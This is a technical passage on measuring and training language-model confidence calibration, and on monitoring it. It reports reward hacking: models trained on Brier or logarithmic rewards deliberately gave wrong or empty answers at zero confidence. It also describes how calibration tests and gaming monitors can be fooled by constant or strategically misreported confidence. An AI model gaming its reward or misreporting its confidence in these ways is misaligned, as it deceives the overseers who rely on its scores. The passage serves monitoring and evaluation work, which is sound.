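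The source of the confidence figure affects all these measures. *REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared several sources on four older models and three sets of questions. ECE averaged 31.1 points for a number stated in words, 29.6 points for agreement among five answers, and 21.8 points when the researchers asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "yes". Calibration figures based on different confidence sources are therefore not comparable, even for the same model.

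### Errors that skip review

Suppose the operator of the system in the table releases answers above 90% confidence without review. The stated confidence implies 30 errors among those 600 answers, but there are 96. Reviewers check only the other 400 answers, which contain 112 errors, so nearly half of the system's 208 errors are released unchecked.

The overall gap of 7.8 points understates this harm, because the answers that skip review are 11 points overconfident. An operator who wants at most 5% of unreviewed answers to be wrong can't achieve that by raising the threshold to any cut-off in this table, since even the most confident answers are wrong 16% of the time.

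### Why optimisation raises confidence

Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

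Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple remedy on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. All four made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers, so a developer who chose between versions by accuracy would have rejected the change. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviewed popular leaderboard evaluations and found only one, WildBench, that gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty.

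Models report high confidence in their guesses partly because a reward that depends only on correctness is the same for a wrong answer at 99% confidence as for one at 50%. Models also start out with high confidence, and this kind of reward gives them no incentive to lower it. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, asked three open models for their confidence on maths problems before any further training. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a confidence below 50%, and the wrong answers clustered at the same high values as the right ones.

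Reinforcement learning can inflate token probabilities more directly, because it makes rewarded responses more likely. A model that maximises accuracy can still spread its probability over several correct responses, since this earns the same reward as putting it all on one. Ma and colleagues therefore go too far in claiming that any such model must end up putting all its probability on a single response, although nothing in the reward preserves the spread.

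Human feedback may also inflate confidence. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), RLHF rewards confident responses whether or not they are correct. Wen and colleagues found that reviewers approved many more wrong answers after RLHF, which is consistent with this claim, although their experiment tested persuasive arguments rather than stated confidence. Selection can have a similar effect without any training. A system that drafts ten answers and submits the one with the highest confidence will favour answers whose confidence is too high.

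### Reasoning models before and after training

Two 2026 papers measured the calibration of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. Both used DeepScaleR, a collection of maths problems, for training. Ma and colleagues tested the model on five sets of maths problems, and Wang and colleagues tested it on eight sets of maths problems and eight sets of general questions.

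| Test | Source of confidence | Accuracy (%) | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Ma and colleagues | Token probabilities | 49.0 to 60.4 | 31.1 to 24.8 |
| Maths, Ma and colleagues | Stated number | 46.4 to 57.4 | 43.5 to 37.2 |
| Maths, Wang and colleagues | Stated number | 59.3 to 64.2 | 34.4 to 31.5 |
| General questions, Wang and colleagues | Stated number | 45.4 to 43.9 | 46.9 to 51.5 |

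Expected calibration error (ECE) fell on maths, the subject of the training, and rose on everything else, probably because confidence went up everywhere while accuracy improved only on maths. If nearly every confidence band was overconfident, mean confidence is roughly accuracy plus ECE. On that assumption, the model in Wang and colleagues' tests became about 2 points more confident on maths, where its accuracy rose by nearly 5 points, and about 3 points more confident on general questions, where its accuracy fell by 1.5 points.

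Ma and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the training made calibration worse. Average confidence on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, rose from about 88% to above 98%. They also report that a version of ECE that counts only overconfident bands rose from 31.2 to 36.2 points. As defined, this measure can't exceed ordinary ECE, but they report an ordinary ECE of 24.8 for the trained model, so at least one of the two figures must be wrong. They also offer a proof that improving accuracy in an overconfident model conflicts with improving calibration. The proof accounts for the rise in confidence but leaves out the rise in accuracy, which narrows the gap between the two. In their own maths tests, accuracy rose enough to reduce ECE.

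*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that the reward matters. It compares copies of Qwen 2.5 3B, Qwen 3 4B and Gemma 4 E2B trained on the same data with different rewards. Rewarding correctness alone generally produced the most overconfident copies, except with Qwen 3 4B on one maths dataset, where many responses were in an invalid format. Some of the other rewards also depended on how well stated confidence matched the outcome, and on the BigMath dataset they produced well-calibrated copies of Qwen 2.5 3B. One of these copies answered 74.8% of the medium-difficulty questions correctly, compared with 75.5% for the copy rewarded only for correctness.

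Whether calibration reduces accuracy is still in dispute. Both papers on Qwen3-8B tested RLCR, a training method that penalises the squared difference between confidence and outcome. Ma and colleagues found that it reduced accuracy on AIME 2024 from 40.0% to 32.8%, but that set has only 30 problems, so the drop is about two problems. Across their five maths sets, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. In Wang and colleagues' maths tests, RLCR was 1.2 points more accurate than training for correctness alone.

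The papers agree more closely on the benefit. With RLCR, ECE on maths was 13.9 points in one and 14.5 in the other, less than half of what correctness-only training gave. On general questions, ECE was still 31.2 points. Good calibration on the subject a model was trained on is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on other subjects. All these models are also far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

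### Figures for recent models

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) gives figures for several large commercial models, some of which already have successors. In one test, the models read values off images of charts and tables and stated their confidence.

| Model | Mean stated confidence | Accuracy | Signed gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 84.3% | +13.5 |
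| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.9% | 97.1% | +0.8 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 93.6% | 95.1% | −1.5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 88.7% | 94.1% | −5.4 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.9% | 96.1% | −6.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89.3% | 97.1% | −7.8 |

Each model answered 34 questions in three variants, so differences of a few points could be due to chance, but Gemini's gap is too large for chance to explain. Oddly, Gemini made most of its errors on the simpler questions, answering 67.6% of those correctly, compared with 92.6% of the two-step questions.

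An easy quiz is a poor test of overconfidence, because a model that always says 98% will look well calibrated if it is nearly always right. Sánchez also gave the models 41 harder tasks that required searching a folder of invented financial documents. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 82.9% of the time when the folder held only the relevant documents, and 78.9% when it also held others. Sánchez reports that models state the same confidence whether they are right or wrong. If GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence stayed at its quiz level, it would be overconfident by 15 percentage points with only the relevant documents and by 19 with the others included. The accuracy figures are somewhat uncertain, because an audit found that several of the paper's conclusions depended on how the software graded the answers.

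Calibration errors are larger on very hard questions. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* contains 2,500 expert-written questions. When the test was new, models typically scored below 10%, with calibration errors above 80 points. On the autumn 2026 leaderboard, the top entry answered 54.8% correctly, with a calibration error of 39 points. The next two entries were almost equally accurate, at 46.5% and 46.4%, but had calibration errors of 20 and 51 points, so accuracy is a poor guide to calibration even among the best models.

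These errors aren't directly comparable with ECE because Scale Labs squares the gap in each band, averages the squares and takes the square root, which gives large gaps more weight. The system with an ECE of 7.8 points would score 8.8 on this measure. Reviewers also considered only questions that several leading models had failed, so the test measures models' confidence on questions selected to be hard for them.

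A model's stated confidence can be informative even on problems nobody has solved. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open geometry conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving, and state a probability for each. They removed 13 after an audit and asked the model to resolve the other 87. The AUROC was 0.714, meaning that a randomly chosen problem the model resolved had a higher stated probability than one it didn't about 71% of the time. This design makes overconfidence more likely, because a model that picks the problems it rates itself most likely to resolve will also pick those whose difficulty it has underestimated.

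### A running monitor

To keep a table like the one above up to date for a system in daily use, a team can draw answers at random each week from every confidence band, including the one that skips review, and have reviewers grade them without seeing the confidence. The team also needs a rule for answers that come without a usable confidence figure. ffrench-Constant and colleagues score a refusal on their four-option questions as a random guess at 25% confidence. Leaving refusals out would make models that refuse the hardest questions look better than they are.

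The error rate among the most confident answers matters most, and checking it takes few reviews. Suppose the team reviews 50 answers from the 95% band. If the confidence is accurate, six or more errors will occur only about 4% of the time, so six errors is a reasonable threshold for an alarm. If the true error rate is 16%, as in the table, the alarm will go off about 83% of the time.

Confidence bands with few answers need an interval that stays valid for small samples, such as the exact binomial interval. The usual formula gives a margin of error of zero when every answer in a band is right, even if the band has only a few answers. For 20 right answers out of 20, the exact interval runs from 83% to 100%, so this result doesn't confirm a stated confidence of 95%. For nine right out of ten, it runs from about 55% to nearly 100%.

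A fixed margin for the signed gap can also mislead when the sample is small. Fang and colleagues had models answer 50 practice questions and kept a running record that labelled a model overconfident when its mean confidence exceeded its accuracy by more than five points. They built the record to show models their own past errors. If it were used as a monitor, a model that reports 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time would have about a 19% chance of being labelled overconfident after 50 answers. With 1,000 answers, five points is about four standard errors, so a false alarm would be very rare.

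The team should also keep a separate table for each type of task, because an average can hide opposite errors. *ConfidenceBench* includes puzzles about moving objects, calculations, recall of specific words from well-known books, and facts that a model couldn't know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on the object puzzles and word recall, but slightly underconfident on the unknowable facts. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types.

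The conditions under which a system answers can matter as much as the type of task. When the relevant documents were mixed with others in Sánchez's test, GPT-5.6 Sol used up its search budget in about a fifth of its attempts and had to answer with what it had found. It was right in 44% of those cases, compared with 88% when it wasn't forced to answer. Pooling the two groups in monitoring would hide an easy way to identify the riskiest answers.

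### Telling inflation from harder cases

The gap can grow without any change in the system. Suppose a model has 92% confidence and 90% accuracy on routine cases, and 85% confidence and 65% accuracy on hard ones. The overall figures then depend on the mix:

| Share of hard cases | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Signed gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90.6% | 85.0% | 5.6 |
| 50% | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 |

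The gap has almost doubled and mean confidence has fallen slightly, but the model behaves exactly as before on each kind of case. An update that inflated confidence would have raised it on the same cases without a matching rise in accuracy.

Real models behave much like this one. Wang and colleagues compared the RLCR-trained Qwen3-8B on two sets of maths problems. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder set, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower, even though its training had penalised miscalibration. Harder tasks will therefore usually widen the gap between confidence and accuracy, even without any new inflation of confidence.

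If the team has sorted its cases by type, it can recalculate the new gap using the old mix. In the example, weighting the new results by 80% routine and 20% hard cases gives 5.6 points again, so the change in mix explains the whole increase. This works only if the types capture the difficulty, because the recalculated gap will still rise if the "routine" cases have become harder.

A more reliable check is to run the old and new versions of the system on the same cases. Suppose the gap was 5.6 points last month and is 13 points this month, after an update. If the old version has a gap of 11 points on this month's cases, harder cases account for 5.4 points of the increase and the update for the other 2. Checking whether the new version states higher confidence requires no grading. Reviewers need to grade answers only to find out whether its accuracy rose as well.

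If the update inflated the model's confidence, the developer can undo the update or retrain the model. But if the cases have become harder, undoing the update won't fix the problem, because the earlier version would be overconfident on them too. Either way, the operator has to reconsider which answers can skip review, because errors in the top confidence band reach users.

The comparison also requires access to the old version, which the provider may have withdrawn. A team can prepare for this by saving each version's answers and confidence figures on a fixed set of graded cases. It can then test any new version on the same set, but it can't find out how a withdrawn version would have handled this month's cases.

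## How confidence scores can be gamed

The system in the calibration table answered 792 of 1,000 questions correctly but was overconfident, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 7.8 points. It could reduce its ECE to zero by stating 79.2% confidence in every answer. That figure would match its overall accuracy, but nobody could use it to decide which answers to check, because the 208 wrong answers would have the same confidence score as the right ones.

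### Calibration and discrimination

The constant figure lacks discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. AUROC, which measures this ability, would fall from 0.60 to 0.50, the level of chance. Foster and Hart (2023) illustrate this with weather that alternates between rainy and dry days. One forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain on rainy days and 0% on dry days, while another gives 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first helps people decide whether to carry an umbrella.

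Something close to this happens in real models. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with a reward for correct answers only. The trained model gave 85% to 100% confidence on every kind of question. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, it was right 90.8% of the time, so its ECE was only 9 points. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it was right 39.5% of the time and its ECE was 60 points. Its AUROC was 0.50 on both. A second copy, trained to state calibrated confidence, had a much worse ECE on CommonsenseQA (30 points) but an AUROC of 0.73. Judged only by ECE on that test, the first copy would look better, even though its confidence did not help separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

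A system can also discriminate perfectly between right and wrong answers and still report misleading confidence. If it gave 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one, its AUROC would be a perfect 1, yet a user who trusted the answers marked 98% would be wrong every time. This fault is easier to repair than giving every answer the same score, because software can replace each score with the accuracy observed at that score, but it can't separate answers that share one score.

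### Scores that reward honest figures

A scoring rule gives each answer a penalty based on the stated confidence $q$ and the outcome $a$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, call a rule proper if reporting the true probability makes the expected penalty as small as possible. The best-known proper rule is the Brier score, $(q-a)^2$. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected penalty is

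$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The system's reported confidence $q$ doesn't affect the term $p(1-p)$, so the system does best by reporting $q = p$, which makes $(q-p)^2$ zero. If the true probability is 80%, the average penalty is 0.16 for an honest report and 0.1825 for a report of 95%.

The logarithmic score is also proper. Its penalty is $-\ln q$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. Setting the derivative of the expected penalty to zero gives $p/q = (1-p)/(1-q)$, which again holds only at $q = p$. A wrong answer at 100% confidence receives an infinite penalty.

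Some reasonable-looking penalties are not proper, meaning that a system can lower its expected penalty by misstating its confidence. One example is the distance $|q-a|$ between the stated confidence $q$ and the outcome $a$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected penalty is $p + q(1-2p)$. When $p$ is above 0.5, this falls as $q$ rises, so a system with a 60% chance of being right minimizes its expected penalty by stating 100%.

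The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. Averaged over many answers, it is the sum of a calibration part, the squared gap between confidence and accuracy at each stated figure, and a refinement part, which measures how mixed right and wrong answers remain among those that share a figure. Lower is better for both. For the system in the calibration table, they come to:

| Stated confidence | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
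|---|---|---|---|
| 95%, 80% or 60%, as before | 0.0077 | 0.1594 | 0.1671 |
| 79.2% for every answer | 0 | 0.1647 | 0.1647 |
| Corrected to 84%, 76% or 60% | 0 | 0.1594 | 0.1594 |

The constant figure scores better than the original ones because overconfidence worsened the system's score more than its weak discrimination improved it. Correcting the original figures gives a better score than either. A monitor that reports a Brier score should therefore also report its calibration and discrimination components and the score that a constant figure would have earned.

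### When the system also chooses the answer

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed answer, but a model in training can also change which answer it gives. If it is trained on the Brier score alone, it can avoid any penalty by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence, while an honest attempt with a 50% chance of success gets an average penalty of 0.25.

Training a model only to improve its confidence score can teach it to give wrong answers with zero confidence, which earns a perfect score. Damani and colleagues took a model that answered 63% of questions correctly and trained it further on the Brier score alone. It ended up giving empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, so its calibration was perfect but its accuracy was 0%. Tan and colleagues got the same result with both the Brier and the logarithmic score. Their model's accuracy was 0.03% or less at every difficulty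 level of four sets of questions.

The remedy in *Beyond Binary Rewards* is RLCR, which adds a point for a correct answer and then subtracts the Brier penalty:

$$R = a - (q-a)^2.$$

Correct answers earn $p$ on average, so the expected reward is

$$p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

Honest reporting is still best, and it earns $p^2$. A deliberate error at zero confidence earns zero, so an honest attempt never scores lower than one. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the system scores highest by giving the answer most likely to be right.

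The guarantee depends on honest reporting. The expected score, $p^2 - (q-p)^2$, is negative if the stated confidence $q$ is more than twice the true probability of success $p$. A model that states 95% confidence on a question where its chance is 40% has an expected score of −0.14, so it would do better by failing on purpose and stating 0%. Lowering its confidence to 40% would raise the score further, but the formula does not determine which of these improvements training finds first. The incentive is also weak on hard questions, where a model with a 10% chance of success has an expected score of only 0.01 even if it reports its confidence honestly.

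Replacing the Brier penalty with the logarithmic penalty breaks the guarantee even for an honest system. At $p = 0.5$, an honest attempt has an expected reward of $0.5 + \ln 0.5 \approx -0.19$, while a deliberate error earns zero. The table gives the expected reward for an honest attempt under four schemes.

| Reward | $p=0.2$ | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.8$ | Deliberate error pays when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
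| Brier penalty alone | −0.16 | −0.25 | −0.16 | $p$ is below 1 |
| Correctness minus Brier | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.64 | never |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | −0.12 | 0 | 0.48 | $p$ is below 0.5 |
| Correctness minus logarithmic | −0.30 | −0.19 | 0.30 | $p$ is below about 0.648 |

Damani and colleagues prove that a proper penalty is safe if, at every confidence level $q$, the bonus for correctness is at least as large as the penalty for a right answer minus the penalty for a wrong one. For the Brier score, that difference is $(1-q)^2 - q^2 = 1-2q$, which never exceeds 1. For the logarithmic score, it is $\ln\frac{1-q}{q}$, which grows without limit as $q$ approaches zero, so no fixed bonus is large enough.

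Tan and colleagues extend this to bonuses that vary with confidence. They show that if the scheme is proper, it is enough to check that a right answer scores at least as much as a wrong one when confidence is close to zero. With the Brier penalty, both score 0. With twice the penalty, a right answer scores −1 and a wrong one 0, which is why a model can gain by deliberately answering wrong.

### What the rewards did in training

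Damani and colleagues trained some copies of Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two passages, and others on maths problems. They removed some of the relevant passages from the HotpotQA training questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure.

| Test | Reward | Accuracy | ECE (points) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 37 | 0.50 |
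| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 0.69 |
| Six other sets, same copies | Correctness only | 53.9% | 46 | 0.50 |
| Six other sets, same copies | RLCR | 56.2% | 21 | 0.68 |
| Maths | Correctness only | 72.9% | 26 | 0.47 |
| Maths | RLCR | 72.7% | 10 | 0.67 |

RLCR improved both calibration and discrimination with almost no loss of accuracy. Part of its advantage comes from a weak comparison, since the correctness-only copies had no training in stating confidence. A separate model trained to predict which of those copies' answers were right matched RLCR's ECE on maths and discriminated better, with an AUROC of 0.78. It did much worse than RLCR on the six unfamiliar sets, where its AUROC was 0.58. Merely prompting the correctness-only copy to reason about its uncertainty reduced its ECE on HotpotQA from 37 points to 34.

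The logarithmic version failed as predicted in a toy task. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. With the logarithmic version, it learned to give an invalid answer at zero confidence nearly every time. With the Brier version, it was right 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 2 points. On HotpotQA, however, the model trained with the logarithmic version still answered 59.5% of questions correctly, and Damani and colleagues saw no deliberate errors.

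Tan and colleagues later found such errors on realistic questions. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on a variant of HotpotQA in which questions are harder when relevant sources are missing, and measured accuracy by difficulty:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
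| Correctness minus logarithmic | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The two unsafe rewards reduced accuracy proportionally more on harder questions, and the logarithmic one, with its higher break-even point, reduced it more than the other. Some of the lost correct answers became "Unknown" at 0% confidence. An operator might welcome that on a question the model would usually get wrong, but the model also abstained on most of the easy questions it could have answered.

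The break-even points don't predict when a model will learn the exploit. On DeepMath, a set of maths problems, both unsafe rewards drove accuracy to almost zero at every difficulty level. On BigMath, another set, accuracy on hard problems was 31.9% with the doubled Brier penalty and 32.3% with a reward for correctness alone, although most of those problems should have been below the break-even point. A safe reward doesn't guarantee good training either. A hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic scores passes the theoretical test, but it reduced accuracy on easy DeepMath problems from 53.1% to 33.1%.

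Tan and colleagues also made the logarithmic reward workable by shrinking its penalty to about a fifth of its original size. With this change, the reward is safe for any chance of success above roughly 0.5%, and accuracy stayed close to that of the correctness-only model.

### Betting on an answer already given

Another way to prevent deliberate errors is to fix the answer before the reward applies. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) treats confidence as a bet. The model answers a question, then states its confidence from 0 to 10 in a separate step. The reward is logarithmic, so higher confidence brings a larger reward if the answer is right and a much larger penalty if it is wrong. Training adjusts only the confidence step, and the software keeps that confidence slightly away from 0% and 100% to avoid infinite penalties.

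On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, this reduced the ECE of Llama-3-8B from 34.6 to 2.3 points and raised its AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. The results on unfamiliar questions again show why a monitor needs both measures. On CommonsenseQA, ECE barely changed with training (28.2 points before, 29.3 after), but AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

A drawback of this separation is that the model can't learn to reason and to judge its reasoning together. When Damani and colleagues tried a similar split with the Brier score, accuracy held at 62.0% and ECE on HotpotQA fell to 8 points, but AUROC reached only 0.53. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) applies the betting reward to medical diagnosis. Its system alternates between learning diagnoses from labelled cases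 and learning confidence from bets, and a second agent uses the confidence to decide whether to order another test. A constant confidence score would do visible harm here, because the second agent could no longer tell when it had enough evidence.

### Passing a calibration test without knowing anything

The constant forecast works only if the forecaster knows the average accuracy and it stays the same. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, prove that a forecaster who can randomise needs neither condition. They imagine a game in which a forecaster gives the probability of rain each day and an opponent chooses the weather. If the forecaster can't randomise, the opponent can choose rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and dry weather otherwise, so that every forecast is at least 50 points from the frequency that follows it. A forecaster who can randomise can bring the stated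 probabilities as close as desired to the observed frequencies on any sequence of weather, without knowing any meteorology.

One strategy that works uses only the record of past forecasts. Suppose the forecaster uses round figures, and it has rained more than 40% of the time after forecasts of 40% but less than 50% of the time after forecasts of 50%. A neighbouring pair like this always exists, because it can't rain less than 0% of the time after a forecast of 0%, or more than 100% of the time after a forecast of 100%. Call the lower figure $l$ and the upper one $u$. Let $x$ be the number of rainy days after forecasts of $l$ minus the number those forecasts implied, and let $y$ be the number of rainy days that forecasts of $u$ implied minus the number that followed them.

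The forecaster now picks the lower figure with probability $y/(x+y)$ and the upper one otherwise. A rainy day ($a = 1$) would worsen the record of the lower figure and improve that of the upper one, and a dry day ($a = 0$) would do the reverse. To a first approximation, half the sum of the squared errors, $\frac{1}{2}(x^2+y^2)$, changes on average by

$$\frac{y}{x+y}\,x(a-l) + \frac{x}{x+y}\,y(u-a) = \frac{xy}{x+y}(u-l).$$

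The weather $a$ cancels out, leaving only the spacing between the two figures, which the forecaster can make as small as necessary. This works because Nature has to choose the weather without knowing which figure the forecaster will draw. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) describes this as the usual assumption, that Nature sees everything the forecaster does except the randomisation.

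*Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) proves the result differently. If Nature had to announce its method for choosing the weather, including any probabilities it uses, the forecaster could pass the test by calculating the probability of rain each day and rounding it. The minimax theorem implies that it doesn't matter who commits first when both sides may randomise, so some randomised forecasting strategy must do as well without the announcement. The proof requires far more forecasts than the cube of the number of steps between 0% and 100%, so daily forecasts in tenths require far more than 1,000 days.

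Stricter tests, such as checking calibration separately on even days or on days after rain, offer limited protection. *Any Inspection is Manipulable* shows that a forecaster who knows a list of such tests can pass them all at once, even if the list is countably infinite. Foster and Vohra also describe a theorem by the economist Alvaro Sandroni about tests that give a verdict after a finite number of forecasts and are very likely to pass a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, whatever they are. An ignorant forecaster can pass any such test with the same high probability. Keeping the test secret doesn't prevent this if the forecaster knows the odds of each possible test, because a random choice among tests with these properties is itself a test with these properties.

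Sandroni's theorem does not apply to a minimum AUROC requirement, because a forecaster who knows the true probabilities can fail that requirement. If the outcomes were coin flips, this forecaster would say 50% every time and fail. Requiring a minimum AUROC therefore risks rejecting an honest system whose cases are all equally uncertain.

Calibration has some value even when it is achieved without knowledge. Foster and Hart prove that people who act on calibrated forecasts have no regret, meaning that they could not have done better by always responding differently to a particular forecast. The constant 79.2% also meets this standard, but someone who received it would have to check either every answer or none.

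### Measures that reward truthful reports

Even a forecaster who knows the true probabilities can improve a calibration score by misreporting them. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which outcomes come in blocks of three. The first is a coin flip, the second is always 0, and the third is always 1, so the honest forecasts are 50%, 0% and 100%. Over 100 blocks, the coin will typically land heads about four times more or fewer than 50, which gives the honest forecaster a small calibration error.

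A strategic forecaster can remove the calibration error. If the coin gives a 1, the forecaster also says 50% for the second outcome, knowing it will be a 0. If the coin gives a 0, the forecaster says 50% for the third outcome, knowing it will be a 1. Each block then has two forecasts of 50%, exactly one of which comes true, so calibration is perfect. But this strategy worsens the Brier score, which averages 0.083 for the honest forecaster and 0.167 for the strategic one, because the strategic forecaster says 50% for an outcome it already knows in every block.

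Haghtalab and colleagues call a measure truthful if honest forecasts minimise its expected penalty, and they found that the existing calibration measures they examined were far from truthful. Proper scoring rules are truthful, but they don't measure calibration alone, since an honest forecast of a coin flip still receives a penalty of 0.25. They propose a measure that computes a smoothed calibration error on a random half of the forecasts, averaged over all possible draws. The forecaster can't tell which past imbalances will count, so correcting them with false forecasts gains little. The expected penalty for honest forecasting is therefore within a constant factor of the lowest possible. *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) extends this work to measures based on the losses of people who act on the forecasts, and notes that one such measure, U-calibration, also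 rewards misreporting.

The first perfectly truthful measure applies to a simpler setting, in which the system makes all its predictions before any outcome is known. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, first prove that, under all the earlier measures, replacing a set of predictions with their average never raises the error and often lowers it. Their own measure, ATB, draws a cut-off $t$ at random between 0 and 1 and splits the $n$ predictions into those below it and those at or above it. It then adds up confidence minus outcome on each side, squares both totals and averages over all cut-offs:

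$$\text{ATB} = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\frac{1}{n^2}\left(\Big(\sum_{q_i<t}(q_i-a_i)\Big)^2+\Big(\sum_{q_i\ge t}(q_i-a_i)\Big)^2\right)\right].$$

If the outcomes are independent, random variation adds the same expected amount whatever the system reports, so misreporting can't reduce it.

Truthful measures remove the incentive to misreport confidence, but they give very little extra credit for informative scores. Suppose the system from the calibration table commits to its corrected scores of 84%, 76% and 60% and then answers 1,000 new questions of the same kind. Its expected ATB is 0.000159, which is slightly better than the 0.000165 it would get by reporting a constant 79.2%. The difference is far too small for a monitor to detect in one sample.

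### Which assumptions matter for a monitor

The Foster–Vohra strategy requires a long run of forecasts, with each outcome revealed before the next forecast is made. A model with fixed weights that never learns whether its answers were right can't use it. A system that remembers how its past answers were graded could, and so could software that adjusts the model's confidence scores as grades arrive. Such software may be doing legitimate recalibration, and the calibration score looks equally good in both cases, so a monitor also needs the AUROC on new answers.

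Reporting the same confidence for every answer is a more likely problem in practice, because a system needs only a rough idea of its average accuracy to do it. Separate calibration tables for each type of task will expose this, because the reported confidence will be too low for easy types and too high for hard ones.

A system may give wrong answers on purpose when the reward for confidence also influences which answer it gives. The warning sign is falling accuracy on a fixed set of questions, counting refusals and zero-confidence answers in the total.

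ATB's independence assumption fails when many questions depend on the same document, since one misreading can make all the answers wrong. Reviewers then have less evidence than the number of answers suggests, and an honest system can look badly calibrated by chance.

Grading errors distort confidence scores even under a proper scoring rule, because the $p$ in the formulas is the probability that the grader will accept the answer. If an LLM judge accepts 90% of a system's answers but only 70% are right, training against that judge will teach the system to state 90% confidence, which is 20 points too high.

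## From flags to a corrected score

A flag is only a sign that a system may have gamed its metric, so evaluators need to know how many of their monitor's flags to believe before they change a score. Take a monitor with a recall of 78.6% and a false positive rate of 6.2%, close to what Akter and colleagues reported for their combined monitor. What its flags are worth depends on how common gaming is:

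| Cases with gaming | Cases flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.9% | 11% |
| 5% | 9.8% | 40% |
| 17.1% | 18.6% | 72% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 89% |

At a 1% base rate of cheating, almost nine in ten flags are false alarms. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat, so low base rates may become more common. A monitor that worked well on their predecessors could then produce mostly false alarms on the newer ones.

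The share of flagged cases is also a poor estimate of the gaming rate. It is nearly seven times too high in the first row of the table and too low in the last. For this monitor, false alarms and misses cancel out only when gaming occurs in about 22% of cases. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) describes the same change from overestimating to underestimating for language models that label harmful posts.

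### Correcting the flag rate

If the monitor's error rates are known, evaluators can work backwards from the flags. With recall $r$, false positive rate $f$ and base rate $b$, the share of cases flagged is

$$\phi = rb + f(1-b).$$

Solving for $b$ gives

$$b = \frac{\phi - f}{r - f}.$$

If the monitor flags 10% of cases, the estimated gaming rate is $(0.10 - 0.062)/(0.786 - 0.062)$, or about 5.2%. Out of 10,000 cases, the monitor would flag about 413 correctly and 587 wrongly, and would miss about 112 cases of gaming. This formula is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

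Evaluators can correct a score by applying the formula to the passes. Suppose a system passed 60% of its tasks and the monitor flagged 10% of those passes. If 5.2% of the passes involved gaming, the honest pass rate was about 56.9%. Removing every flagged pass would give 54%, which is too low because it excludes honest passes that the monitor flagged by mistake. Removing only the flagged passes that reviewers confirm as gaming would give 57.5%, which is too high because it includes gaming that the monitor missed. Evaluators also need to measure the monitor's error rates on passes, since gaming may be easier to detect in failed runs.

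### When the correction breaks down

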